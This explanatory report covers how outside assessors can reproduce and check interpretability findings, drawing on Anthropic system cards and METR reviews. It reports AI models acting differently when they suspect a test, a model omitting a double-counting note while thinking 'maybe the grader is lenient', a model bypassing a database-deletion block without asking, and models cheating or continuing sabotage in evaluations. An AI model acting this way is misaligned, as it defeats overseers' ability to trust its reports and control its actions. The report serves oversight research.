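# Making interpretability findings reproducible and checkable in third-party AI assessments

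## Interpretability findings and what an outside assessor must check

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between input and output. These models are neural networks, very long calculations whose fixed numbers, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer, so a network's source code doesn't show how it reaches its outputs. An interpretability finding is a statement about that inner calculation, based on the model's internal values and not only on its outputs, such as the statement that a chatbot's internal values differ in a regular way when it writes something false. Developers now offer such findings as evidence that a model is safe to release. An assessor, a person or body outside the developer that checks the developer's claims, then has to decide how far to rely on these findings, which is hard even for networks small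 enough to test completely.

### Two explanations of the same networks

The best-documented case concerns networks that learned to combine permutations of five items. A permutation is a way of reordering the items. There are 120 of them, and applying one after another always gives the same result as a single permutation. The network receives two permutations and outputs the one that results from combining them. Between input and output it has a single layer of units called neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. There are only 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test them all.

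Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks by way of matrices. Mathematicians can write each permutation as a square table of numbers in such a way that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined permutation. A scheme of this kind is a representation, written ρ. On this account the network stores the tables, multiplies them in its middle layer, and scores each candidate answer c for inputs a and b as

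score(c) = tr[ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)]

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the table's diagonal. The score peaks when c is the right answer, because the three tables then cancel out. The evidence looked strong. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, the input and output weights resembled a stored list of tables, and the team could extract the multiplied tables from the middle layer. Deleting the part of the scores that the account treated as noise did no harm.

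In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up, trained 128 networks on the five-item task and reached a different explanation. They concluded that the neurons track cosets, which are families of permutations that share a property, such as sending item 1 to place 5. A neuron's two numbers cancel to zero when the combined permutation belongs to its family. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of item and place, are enough to determine the combined permutation. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well, and they could not find the rest. They saw no stored tables and no multiplication of tables, except for the sign representation, whose "table" is a single number, +1 if an even number of two-item swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does.

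Both papers had passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then trained 100 more networks and found both patterns in every one. Each earlier account described single neurons correctly but left unclear how they work together. To compare the explanations, the team turned them into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, faster than testing every input. For the coset account, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for every network. For the team's own account, which combines the two patterns, it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and computing it took about a third as long as testing every input. The team claims to understand only about half of its networks. It also warns that a guarantee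 of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, since something may be lost in turning prose into a program.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two studies as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods, and uses the case to call for shared reviewing guidelines. Both studies examined the same task and architecture, but they used different measures. One team measured how closely weights and outputs matched the tables, chiefly in a single network. The other measured how little each neuron varied within a coset, and ran different deletions. These networks score well on both measures, but a score on one cannot be converted into a score on the other.

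The experiments meant to settle the matter could not do so either. Stander and colleagues altered their networks in targeted ways and found the effects they would expect if the networks used cosets. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that task has no cosets for a network to use, yet the effects were in the same direction. Swapping the weights for the two inputs reduced accuracy to 3.85%, compared with 1% in the original experiment, and letting neurons pass on the size of a negative sum lowered the error. Later work still uses both explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) bases a unifying account on approximate cosets, while *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) starts from representations.

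### What the methods take in and give out

Safety claims concern language models, which are far larger. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recalculates these lists, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next token. The numbers in between are called activations. They change with every text, while the model's weights stay fixed.

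A *probe* converts a model's activations into a score for one property. To build one, an analyst might sort customer emails into complaints and other messages, record the activations while the model processes each email, and train a small classifier on them to distinguish the two groups. For a new email, the probe might return a score of 0.9 for "complaint". That score shows that the activations carry information correlated with complaints, but the model may not use that information when it drafts a reply. Lan and colleagues list mistaking the presence of information for its use as the standard pitfall of probing.

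A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite the same activations as a sum of a few items, in varying amounts, from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary item is called a feature. For a sentence about a Paris bakery, the active features might be labeled "France" and "bread". People or other AI models add the labels afterwards, and a label can be too broad, meaning that the feature stays inactive on some texts the label covers.

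*Steering* changes activations as well as reading them. The analyst adds or subtracts a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers, at a chosen strength to alter the model's behaviour. For example, adding a "formal" direction while a chatbot drafts a note to a landlord may change "hi" to "Dear Mr Hughes". The effect can weaken on prompts unlike those the analyst tried.

*Activation patching* resembles what a mechanic does with two identical cars when one will not start: move the battery across and turn the key. It takes in two prompts and a location in the model, and gives out a number for how much of the behaviour moved. With "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", the analyst saves the activations from the France run, inserts those of one component into the Italy run, and records the shift towards "Paris". For a component k and a measure F, the patching score is

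Δ(k) = F(Italy run with k replaced) − F(Italy run)

and analysts usually take a large score as a sign that k contributes to the behaviour.

A *circuit* is a part of the network said to carry out one behaviour. Circuit discovery takes a model, a task, a measure and a cut-off, and returns a list of components and connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections to choose from in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. High patching scores are not enough to establish a circuit. The analyst must also show that removing any one component or connection makes the circuit perform worse, or the list may include parts the circuit does not need.

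### Repeating a finding

*Reproduction* means getting the same result from the same model, data, code and settings. *Replication* means reaching the same conclusion with new data, a retrained tool or an independent analyst. *Robustness* means the conclusion stays the same when defensible analytic choices change, such as the measure, the cut-off or the wording of prompts. Usage varies, and Lan and colleagues swap the meanings of the first two terms, so an assessor should check which sense a report intends.

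A hypothetical hospital case in the same paper shows how much the three can differ. A model processes short patient descriptions and labels the urgent ones. A study uses activation patching to identify the components responsible for flagging heart attacks. Auditors fix the model version, code, data and random seeds, rerun the analysis on held-out prompts, and find headline effects of similar size. The study measured success as a rise in the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the gap between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the components that had looked important show no effect or a negative one.

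For example, suppose the model gives "urgent", "non urgent" and "unclear" a raw score of 2 each, so that each has a probability of one third. A patch that lowers only the score for "unclear" to 0 raises the probability of "urgent" to about 47%. It raises the probability of "non urgent" by the same amount, so the two remain equally likely.

So the finding can be reproduced but is not robust. It also fails replication if the second analyst is free to choose the measure, because an analyst who started with the score gap would have identified different components. The auditors missed the fault when they tested the held-back prompts because they reused the original measure along with the rest of the method.

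### The chain from model to report

Before a finding reaches an assessor, someone takes a model, applies a tool, makes analytic choices, obtains a result, draws a claim from it and writes a report. The permutation studies encountered problems at every one of these steps.

| Link | What happened in the permutation studies | What an assessor must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Networks trained alike from different random starts used different representations | Is this the model that the claim is about? |
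| Tool | The automatic labelling of neurons gave different output from run to run | Does the tool detect what its label promises, and would a rebuilt one do the same? |
| Analytic choices | One team measured fit to tables, the other variation within cosets | Which other choices were defensible, and does the conclusion survive them? |
| Result | The second team could not find the stored tables that the first had reported | Do the same materials give the same numbers? |
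| Claim | Tests of the coset account came out alike where cosets were impossible | Would the result have looked different if the claim were false? |
| Report | The third account covers about half of the networks | Can a reader trace each statement to a result and see where the finding fails? |

A finding about one trained network does not carry over by default to its successor, even when the training recipe is identical. Chughtai and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights, changed which representations the network learned. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers can still find out only after training which representations it has selected.

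Whether a weakness in one step matters can depend on the steps that follow. Wu and colleagues ran their fragile labelling step several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. This was harmless because the program checks any labels against the weights, and its guarantee holds even if the labels are wrong. If a developer picked the best of several runs of a lie-detecting probe without such a check, the reported accuracy would be too high.

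A research paper can leave a weak link in its argument because other researchers will test it. The three permutation papers appeared over twenty months, each team released its code, and nobody had to act on the answer in the meantime. The first paper was incomplete but useful, since both later teams built on it. But a release decision has a deadline, and whoever makes it may see only one analysis. Mahale distinguishes published explanations from those a company files with a regulator, and holds that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. In Mahale's test, on one small model and one task, the statement drawn from a circuit differed in 73% of pairs of defensible settings.

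How a model reaches its answers matters even when it behaves well, as the networks in both rival accounts do on nearly every input. Lan and colleagues consider the view that if steering works, it works, and answer that someone still has to define "works" using data that resemble real use. *Math for AI safety* gives a stronger reason. Two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on inputs unlike any in their training, depending on which algorithm each has learned. With 14,400 possible inputs, an assessor could ignore the algorithm and check them all, but nobody can do that for a language model. A developer who cites internal evidence is usually asking the assessor to trust the model on inputs that nobody has tried. If the explanation is plausible but wrong, the assessor has no behavioural test on those inputs to catch the mistake.

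## How interpretability findings are used in safety assessments today

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model, describing how it tested the model and why it decided to release it. Most of the safety evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is behavioural, meaning that staff or other AI models put the model in a situation and record what it does. Staff use interpretability to investigate questions that behaviour leaves open, such as why the model did something odd. Another such question is whether the model behaved well only because it had noticed the test, and Anthropic's safety argument depends partly on the answer.

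### Explaining odd behaviour

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used its features to look for concepts such as deception and distress. It also used attribution graphs and activation oracles, which produce richer explanations. An *attribution graph* shows which features influenced which others as the model processed a single text and produced its output. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model trained further to take activations as input and describe in plain language what they represent. When given only the activations at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle described a children's rhyme, probably about a rabbit.

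Anthropic applied all of these methods to a test in which a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features associated with bugs and deception were active, so staff asked whether the model was lying. The attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its answer. But deception features also became active just after the model wrote "491", and at that point the oracle's output described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. Anthropic concluded that the model had made the substitution without meaning to deceive, and had then recognised it as misleading.

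A traced computation supports the account of where 491 came from. The claim that the model then recognised its own deception has weaker support, because the transcript reads like a deception at that point and the oracle could produce the same description from activations that merely encode what the text says. An analyst who had stopped at the SAE features would have reported that the model lies about its tools, while one who had stopped at the graph would have reported a harmless mix-up.

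The card also includes a negative finding, meaning that a search of a model's internals found no sign of a problem. Staff compared snapshots of the model saved during training, inspected by hand the features whose activity had changed most, and saw nothing particularly concerning. The value of such a result depends on how well the search can catch a problem. Anthropic has some evidence that it can, because the same comparison on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revealed a dramatic rise in awareness of being tested. Anthropic has less evidence that the feature labels stayed accurate. It trained the SAE on one snapshot and checked that the SAE could still reconstruct the activations of others about as well, with about as few features. An SAE could pass that check even if the feature labelled "deception" had come to respond to something else.

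### Suppressing the sense of being tested

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for reward, features related to being tested became active in about one transcript in 1,000 for reasons that Anthropic staff judged to be genuine. In most of those cases, the model also wrote that it suspected a test. To find out how much this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic used steering to suppress it and reran its safety tests.

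Staff first needed a direction in the activations that stood for "this is a test". They wrote two nearly identical prompts. One described the assistant as an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", the other as an AI having a conversation with a user. They recorded the model's activations for both and subtracted one set from the other at every layer:

v(layer) = activations(testing prompt) − activations(conversation prompt)

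While the model took its safety tests, they subtracted a small amount of this direction from its activations:

new activations(layer) = activations(layer) − 0.1 × c × v(layer)

The number c is a single scaling factor for all layers. Staff chose it so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer. A strength of 0.1 therefore makes a change roughly a tenth of that size. At higher strengths, the model produced broken or strange output too often.

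Anthropic built three more directions for the same purpose. One came from prompts that contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The other two came from a published set of prompts that describe test and non-test settings, and differed in how the activations were recorded. Steering along any direction might change a model's behaviour, regardless of what the direction represents, so Anthropic also steered with several control directions. These came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure but no bearing on safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

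Only the testing-versus-conversation direction had a clear effect. In the automated behavioural audit, where one AI model sets up situations for another and a model scores the results, the steered Opus 4.6 said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Self-preservation and unprompted deception of users rose less. The control directions and the other three directions meant to capture test awareness had much smaller effects.

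Results on most other tests did not change. Rates of blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime, flattery and willingness to help deceive a user all stayed near zero. Staff also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, in two sets of biology questions. Suppressing the model's test awareness or its tendency to refuse did not significantly change its scores.

These null results would be reassuring if the steered model had believed the situations were real. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail test, which it describes as one of its less realistic ones. It sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses, had the activation oracle describe the activations at each, and counted the transcript as aware if Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that any description mentioned being tested. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness of being tested. It also substantially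 reduced the unspoken awareness that the oracle reported, but the rate remained fairly high. The near-zero blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

The size of that remaining awareness is uncertain because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this check. If the oracle and grader wrongly reported awareness at 1% of tokens, with errors independent across tokens, then at 50 tokens per transcript about 40% of transcripts from an unsuspecting model would count as aware. The drop under steering is also hard to interpret, because the oracle reads the same activations from which staff have subtracted a "testing" direction. It might mention testing less often even if the model's behaviour still depended on suspecting a test.

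Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than its test results suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users. The published results do not show which explanation is correct. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. All four directions were supposed to capture the same thing, but if Anthropic had tried only the fiction-versus-reality pair, it would have reported that suppressing test awareness made little difference.

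### What an outsider could repeat

Anthropic describes the steering experiment in more detail than it does most of its internal analyses, but not in enough detail for a reader to repeat it.

| Ingredient | What the card provides | What an outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and release version | The weights, and so any way to read or change activations |
| Prompts for the directions | Wording of two test-awareness pairs and one control pair, and the source of the other test-awareness prompts | The remaining control pairs and their number |
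| Steering recipe | Layers, scaling rule and strength | The code, and the token positions at which steering applied |
| SAE and feature labels | Approximate layer, and examples of what activates selected features | The SAE itself and the full set of labels |
| Activation oracle | A description and sample outputs | The oracle and its training method, which Anthropic promised for later work |
| Behavioural tests | Names, descriptions and charts of scores | The version of the audit used for the steered runs |
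| Sample sizes | 50 tokens per transcript for the oracle check | The number of transcripts behind each steered result |

The missing SAE matters for the feature findings but not for this one, because the directions came from pairs of prompts. However, the weights are also missing, and without them nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the result, even with complete instructions.

A researcher could usefully test the method by trying the published prompts and strength on a model whose weights are public. If a sentence about trains changed behaviour as much as a sentence about testing, confidence in the technique should fall. But this experiment would not settle whether Opus 4.6 behaves worse when it stops suspecting a test, because that claim is specific to Opus 4.6's weights.

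Even an assessor with full access would face a smaller obstacle, because Anthropic ran the steered audits on a slightly earlier version of its auditing system than the main audits. Anthropic warns that the numbers may not match exactly. An assessor who reran the experiment on the current system and got a different rate would not know whether the finding had failed to replicate or the change of version had caused the difference.

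### What Anthropic concluded and what METR checked

Anthropic uses the steering result in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, which argues that the model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. One of the report's main claims is that Opus 4.6 could hardly hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says the biggest challenge to its alignment assessment, the part of its testing that looks for harmful goals and behaviour, is that the model can recognise tests. The first of the seven measures it lists against this problem is steering, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations that its argument depends on both with and without it. The other six make the tests more realistic or draw on records of the model's real work.

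Anthropic states that it doesn't yet understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive verdict, and it relies on several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion rather than on internal evidence alone. That fairly describes the state of the field. Still, steering is the only one of the seven measures that tries to change what the model believes about its situation, and it left much of the measured suspicion in place, so readers have to judge how much weight to give it.

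METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a revised version of the report and agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It was not convinced by the report's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, the only claim for which it marked its agreement as "Uncertain". Its main objection was that models can probably recognise artificial scenarios, so good behaviour in them is hard to interpret without a closer study of how often this happens and how it affects their behaviour.

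A month before METR's review, Anthropic published a steering experiment on evaluation awareness in its system card. METR lists the system card among its evidence but does not discuss the steering results. It recommends that Anthropic investigate the presence and effects of evaluation awareness, without explaining why the existing experiment was not enough. The main external review of the safety case therefore gives no opinion on the internal finding most relevant to its central disagreement.

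METR did not rerun it either. The evidence METR lists does not include access to activations or a repeat of any internal analysis. It received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also drew on its own behavioural tests, in which it found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated and five where Opus 4.5 did, though it warns that the comparison was not like for like. METR agreed on the overall risk, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

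The questions revealed problems that readers of the published documents could not have seen. METR learned privately that a test of Opus 4.6's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological flaws and had probably overstated that ability. METR became slightly less worried about the test result but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Something similar had happened the year before, when METR reviewed the case for two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. One concerned whether training had put pressure on the models to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning they write before answering. If it had, the absence of bad intentions in that reasoning would be weak evidence that the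 models had none. Anthropic first indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time of publication it had interviewed one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify other figures, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models. METR still thought that test awareness might distort the alignment assessment more than Anthropic claimed. A model could learn during training to recognise a test without reasoning about it in words, so its written reasoning would not reveal that it had recognised the test.

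Reading and questioning can correct a developer's account, but the corrections came from Anthropic's own staff after someone asked the right question. If staff had computed a steering direction from the wrong snapshot or with a faulty script, a written answer would probably have repeated the mistake. In 2026 Anthropic also held a general right to veto METR's review. METR wants that right limited in future to redacting sensitive details. Anthropic used its editorial control to have one minor point reworded, and METR reports that none of its main conclusions depended on the removed information.

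### From directions to written descriptions

Anthropic repeated the steering test on a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. One of the control directions, which were meant to be meaningless, reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much as the real directions did. The controls had a much smaller effect in the behavioural audit of Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.8 result makes it unclear whether a steered model stops mentioning tests because it no longer suspects one or because changing its activations has disturbed it in some general way.

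This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures the property it is named after. The same doubt applies to a second result from the Opus 4.8 card. A tool that translates activations into words found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned one. The model visibly speculated about how to satisfy a grader against the intent of the task in about 0.1% of episodes. These rates measure different things, since most thoughts about a grader involve no attempt to exploit it. A narrower internal measure, which counted only exploitative thoughts, gave about 0.5%, though Anthropic notes that this rate depends on the prompt and includes cases it considers benign. An assessor cannot tell from the rates alone whether the model's visible reasoning omits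 many of its thoughts about graders or the tool responds to any text that resembles an exam, which would make the 5% figure too high.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, written descriptions of this kind had become the core of the white-box section. They come from a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns the activations at each token into a short description. Anthropic gave this tool to a Claude model acting as investigator and asked it to look for cases where the assessed model's activations did not match its stated reasoning or contained something it had not expressed. A Claude model then grouped the cases, and people reviewed the groups.

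In one case, an expense audit, a receipt had triggered two overlapping rules, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, Opus 5 planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the descriptions of its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The final report contained the double-counted total and no note. In another case, a policy had blocked the model from deleting rows from a live database, and the model found a way around the block without asking. The user had not approved this, but the descriptions just before this step suggested that the model believed the user had.

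These are useful leads that someone reading only the visible reasoning would have missed. They do not yet show that thoughts of a lenient grader caused the missing note, because Anthropic reports no experiment that removed the grader representation and checked whether the note came back. They also do not show how common such thoughts are, because the investigator mostly saw transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning, and Anthropic gives no rates for the groups it found.

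Anthropic is cautious about some of these descriptions. When the model wrote notes for its own future sessions, the tool repeatedly produced the phrase "self-preservation". Staff observed that the wording was descriptive and in the third person, not an expressed wish to survive, and did not consider it concerning in itself. This seems sensible, but a different analyst could have taken the same phrase as a sign of a dangerous drive, and the card gives no rule for deciding when a description should count as evidence.

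These analyses also use Claude models at nearly every stage. The oracle for Opus 4.6 was built from an early snapshot of that model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its descriptions. For Opus 5, a Claude model both investigated and sorted. Models from one family may share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, such as checking training tasks for bad incentives, ideally with people verifying the results. The same precaution would make sense for interpretability findings.

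The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contributed a statement to the Opus 5 card. The institute tested a pre-release version with access to the model's full written reasoning, and its published results cover that reasoning and the model's behavior, not its activations. In 1,482 runs where the model had to continue work that was already undermining safety research, the model actively continued the sabotage only twice. It mentioned the possibility of being tested 9.8% of the time in the institute's main sabotage test, but when asked directly to compare pairs, it could tell real transcripts from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy.

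According to the statement in Anthropic's card, there is some evidence that models can act on an awareness of being tested without mentioning it. The institute therefore could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. Internal evidence could in principle resolve this doubt, but the readings in the card come from an earlier training snapshot of Opus 5, and mostly from transcripts already flagged as suspicious. They therefore cannot show whether the model suspected a test in the runs where it behaved well for the institute.

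## Re-running an analysis and proving which model it was run on

To repeat the internal readings in the Opus 5 system card, an assessor would need the earlier model snapshot that Anthropic used. They would also need to know the exact input text, where in the model's computation Anthropic read the activations, and what hardware it used. Reproduction is the easiest test for a finding to pass, but if a re-run fails and the record has gaps, the assessor cannot tell whether the finding was wrong or a setting was missing.

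### A complete record for one steering result

Suppose an analyst claims to have found a direction for formal writing in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model whose weights Meta has published. The direction comes from one feature of an SAE. The analyst adds this direction to the model's activations while it writes 200 letters, and 142 of them open with "Dear", compared with 31 of 200 without steering.

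The case is invented, but another person could repeat it with the record below. The record identifies each file by its hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash.

| Item | Entry in the record | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Release name and a hash of every weight file | The direction may no longer stand for formality |
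| Tokenizer and chat template | Hashes of both files, and the date given to the template | The model receives different tokens, so its activations change |
| Prompts | All 200 in a file, including spaces and line breaks | A stray space can change the tokens |
| Layer | Output of layer 14, counting from 0 | Counting from 1 moves the change to a neighbouring layer |
| Token positions | Every token of the reply, none of the prompt | Steering the prompt as well changes how the model processes the request |
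| Strength | Direction scaled to length 1, then multiplied by 6 | Without the scaling, a strength of 6 could do nothing or produce nonsense |
| SAE | Hash of its weight file, and feature number 20,417 | In a retrained SAE, that number belongs to an unrelated feature |
| Feature label | "Formal letters", with the name and version of the language model that wrote it, its instructions and the example texts | The counts stay the same, but the claim about them changes |
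| Precision | 32-bit numbers throughout | Rounding can change the model's choice of words |
| Hardware and batch | One NVIDIA A100 processor, eight prompts at a time | Sums run in a different order and round differently |
| Randomness | Temperature 0.7, and one numbered seed per letter | The model writes different letters |
| Software | The analyst's code and the version of every library | A new default setting can alter any item above |
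| Measure | The first word is "Dear" | A rule that also accepts "Good morning" gives a different count |
| Outputs | The tokens of all 400 letters | Nobody can check the activations separately from the writing |

The chat template, a small file that wraps the user's message in markers showing who is speaking, is easy to overlook. Meta's template for Llama 3.2 also inserts the current date unless the user supplies one, so an analyst who runs the same script a day later gives the model a different prompt. If the new date is one token longer, every token after it shifts by one position, and "token 40" refers to a different word.

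The finding also depends on the feature label, which a language model writes. If a newer version of that model labels the feature "letters to officials", the analyst will report a different finding from the same steered letters, 142 of which open with "Dear". Providers can also update or withdraw a hosted model, so the record has to keep the label and the material it was based on.

### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

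Even with all these items fixed except the batch and the hardware, two runs may disagree. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of a sum can affect the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format in which language models commonly run. The next number BF16 can store after 1 is about 1.0078, and anything in between has to round to one or the other:

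(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1, because each small number disappears when added to 1

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same answer.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into parts that it computes in parallel. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the order in which the GPU combines these parts can depend on scheduling, the low-level routine the software picks, and the batch size, which is the number of texts the GPU processes together. A busy server may batch an analyst's prompt with other people's requests, so the order can change from one minute to the next on the same machine.

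Rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one ranks first, and that token affects everything the model writes afterwards. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes prompts that produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch, even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the top-scoring token.

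Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, was the least stable. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points (nearly three problems) in BF16 and zero in FP32. Two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than two points in BF16, probably because a near tie has fewer chances to occur in a shorter answer.

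FP32 does not remove the problem completely. On a set of easy programming tasks, the same DeepSeek model's results still varied by 0.37 points. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has finer steps than BF16 but did not always help. A second reasoning model, built on Llama, was less stable in FP16 than in BF16 on the mathematics problems.

Yuan and colleagues recorded answers and token probabilities, not activations. But the probabilities are calculated from the activations, so the activations must have shifted too. At one point where two runs diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The text up to that point was identical, so rounding alone moved the probability of "know" by three points.

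A shift of that size would barely affect most probe scores. It matters more where a method has a cut-off, such as a rule that counts a feature as active above a certain value. It matters most when the model writes the text under study, because the shift can change a word, and from then on the analyst is comparing activations from two different texts.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which have a further cut-off. A layer in these models contains many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, whose output may differ by far more than a rounding error. Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert accepts, so tokens from other texts in the batch can displace a given token. The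 four models in the study have no experts, so its figures don't include these effects.

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. They also offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32. Otherwise, they advise several runs with random sampling, reported as an average with error bars. An assessor may need both the FP32 run and the sampled runs, because a model served to users in BF16 rounds more coarsely than the same model analyzed in FP32.

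The assessor can use the saved letters to test the activations separately from the writing. If the assessor feeds the 400 letters back through the model, the activations should match the originals to within rounding error. A large gap suggests a wrong checkpoint, layer or template. If the assessor generates new letters, the count should be close to 142 but may differ. Reusing the seeds doesn't guarantee the same letters on other hardware, because a shift in the probabilities can make the same random draw select a different word.

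Random variation between runs determines how closely the counts should match. If each steered letter independently has a 71% chance of opening with "Dear", two correct runs with different seeds will differ by eight letters or more about two times in five. An assessor who required agreement within 5% would reject all of those re-runs.

### What the open tools keep

Researchers can do most of this work with free software, at least on small and medium models with public weights. They need remote services for the largest open models. None of the four best-known tools keeps the whole record.

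TransformerLens, a programming library for reading and changing activations, gives every location in a model a fixed name, so an analyst can specify whether "layer 14" means the point before or after that layer's calculation. However, its original loading function rewrites the weights by default into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. For GPT-2, this leaves the output probabilities the same apart from rounding but changes the activations, so a direction found in the original model may not work in the rewritten one. The analyst has to record which form was used and save the prompts, seeds and hardware details separately.

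SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, stores a settings file with each SAE. The file gives the model's name, where in the model the activations were taken, and whether the input began with a start-of-text token. A name is weaker evidence than a hash because the files behind a name can change. Feature labels are kept elsewhere, often on Neuronpedia. This website displays features from public SAEs with example texts and shows which language model wrote each label.

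Circuit-tracer, which Anthropic released for building attribution graphs on open models, comes closest to saving a complete result. Its graph file holds the prompt, the tokens, the active features and the strength of the connections between them, but not the batch size or processor type.

Some findings concern how a model came to behave as it does, and repeating them requires more than a record of the finished model. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, publishes its Olmo models with their training data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used these materials to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Ai2 (2026) describes how this stage improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to answer harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change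 to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It then altered the data and measured the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints.

Ai2 has an interest in promoting its openness, but anyone with enough computing power can check the claim. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its comparison of Opus 4.6 training snapshots, because the snapshots and the training data are private.

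### How often re-runs succeed

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to re-run 30 interpretability projects. Ten were studies that human researchers had published with code. AI research agents had produced the other 20, of which half attempted to repeat well-known results and half explored open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. A checking agent received each project's plan and code, but not its report, and tried to recreate the results. Another agent compared the outcome with the original. The team ran each check three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

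At least one reproducibility item failed in 93% of the projects. That figure overstates the problems, since the checklist also penalises duplicated code, and human experts mostly disagreed with the agent about that item. The new numbers differed from the originals by more than 5% in 37% of projects, but the conclusions differed in only one of the 30 (3%).

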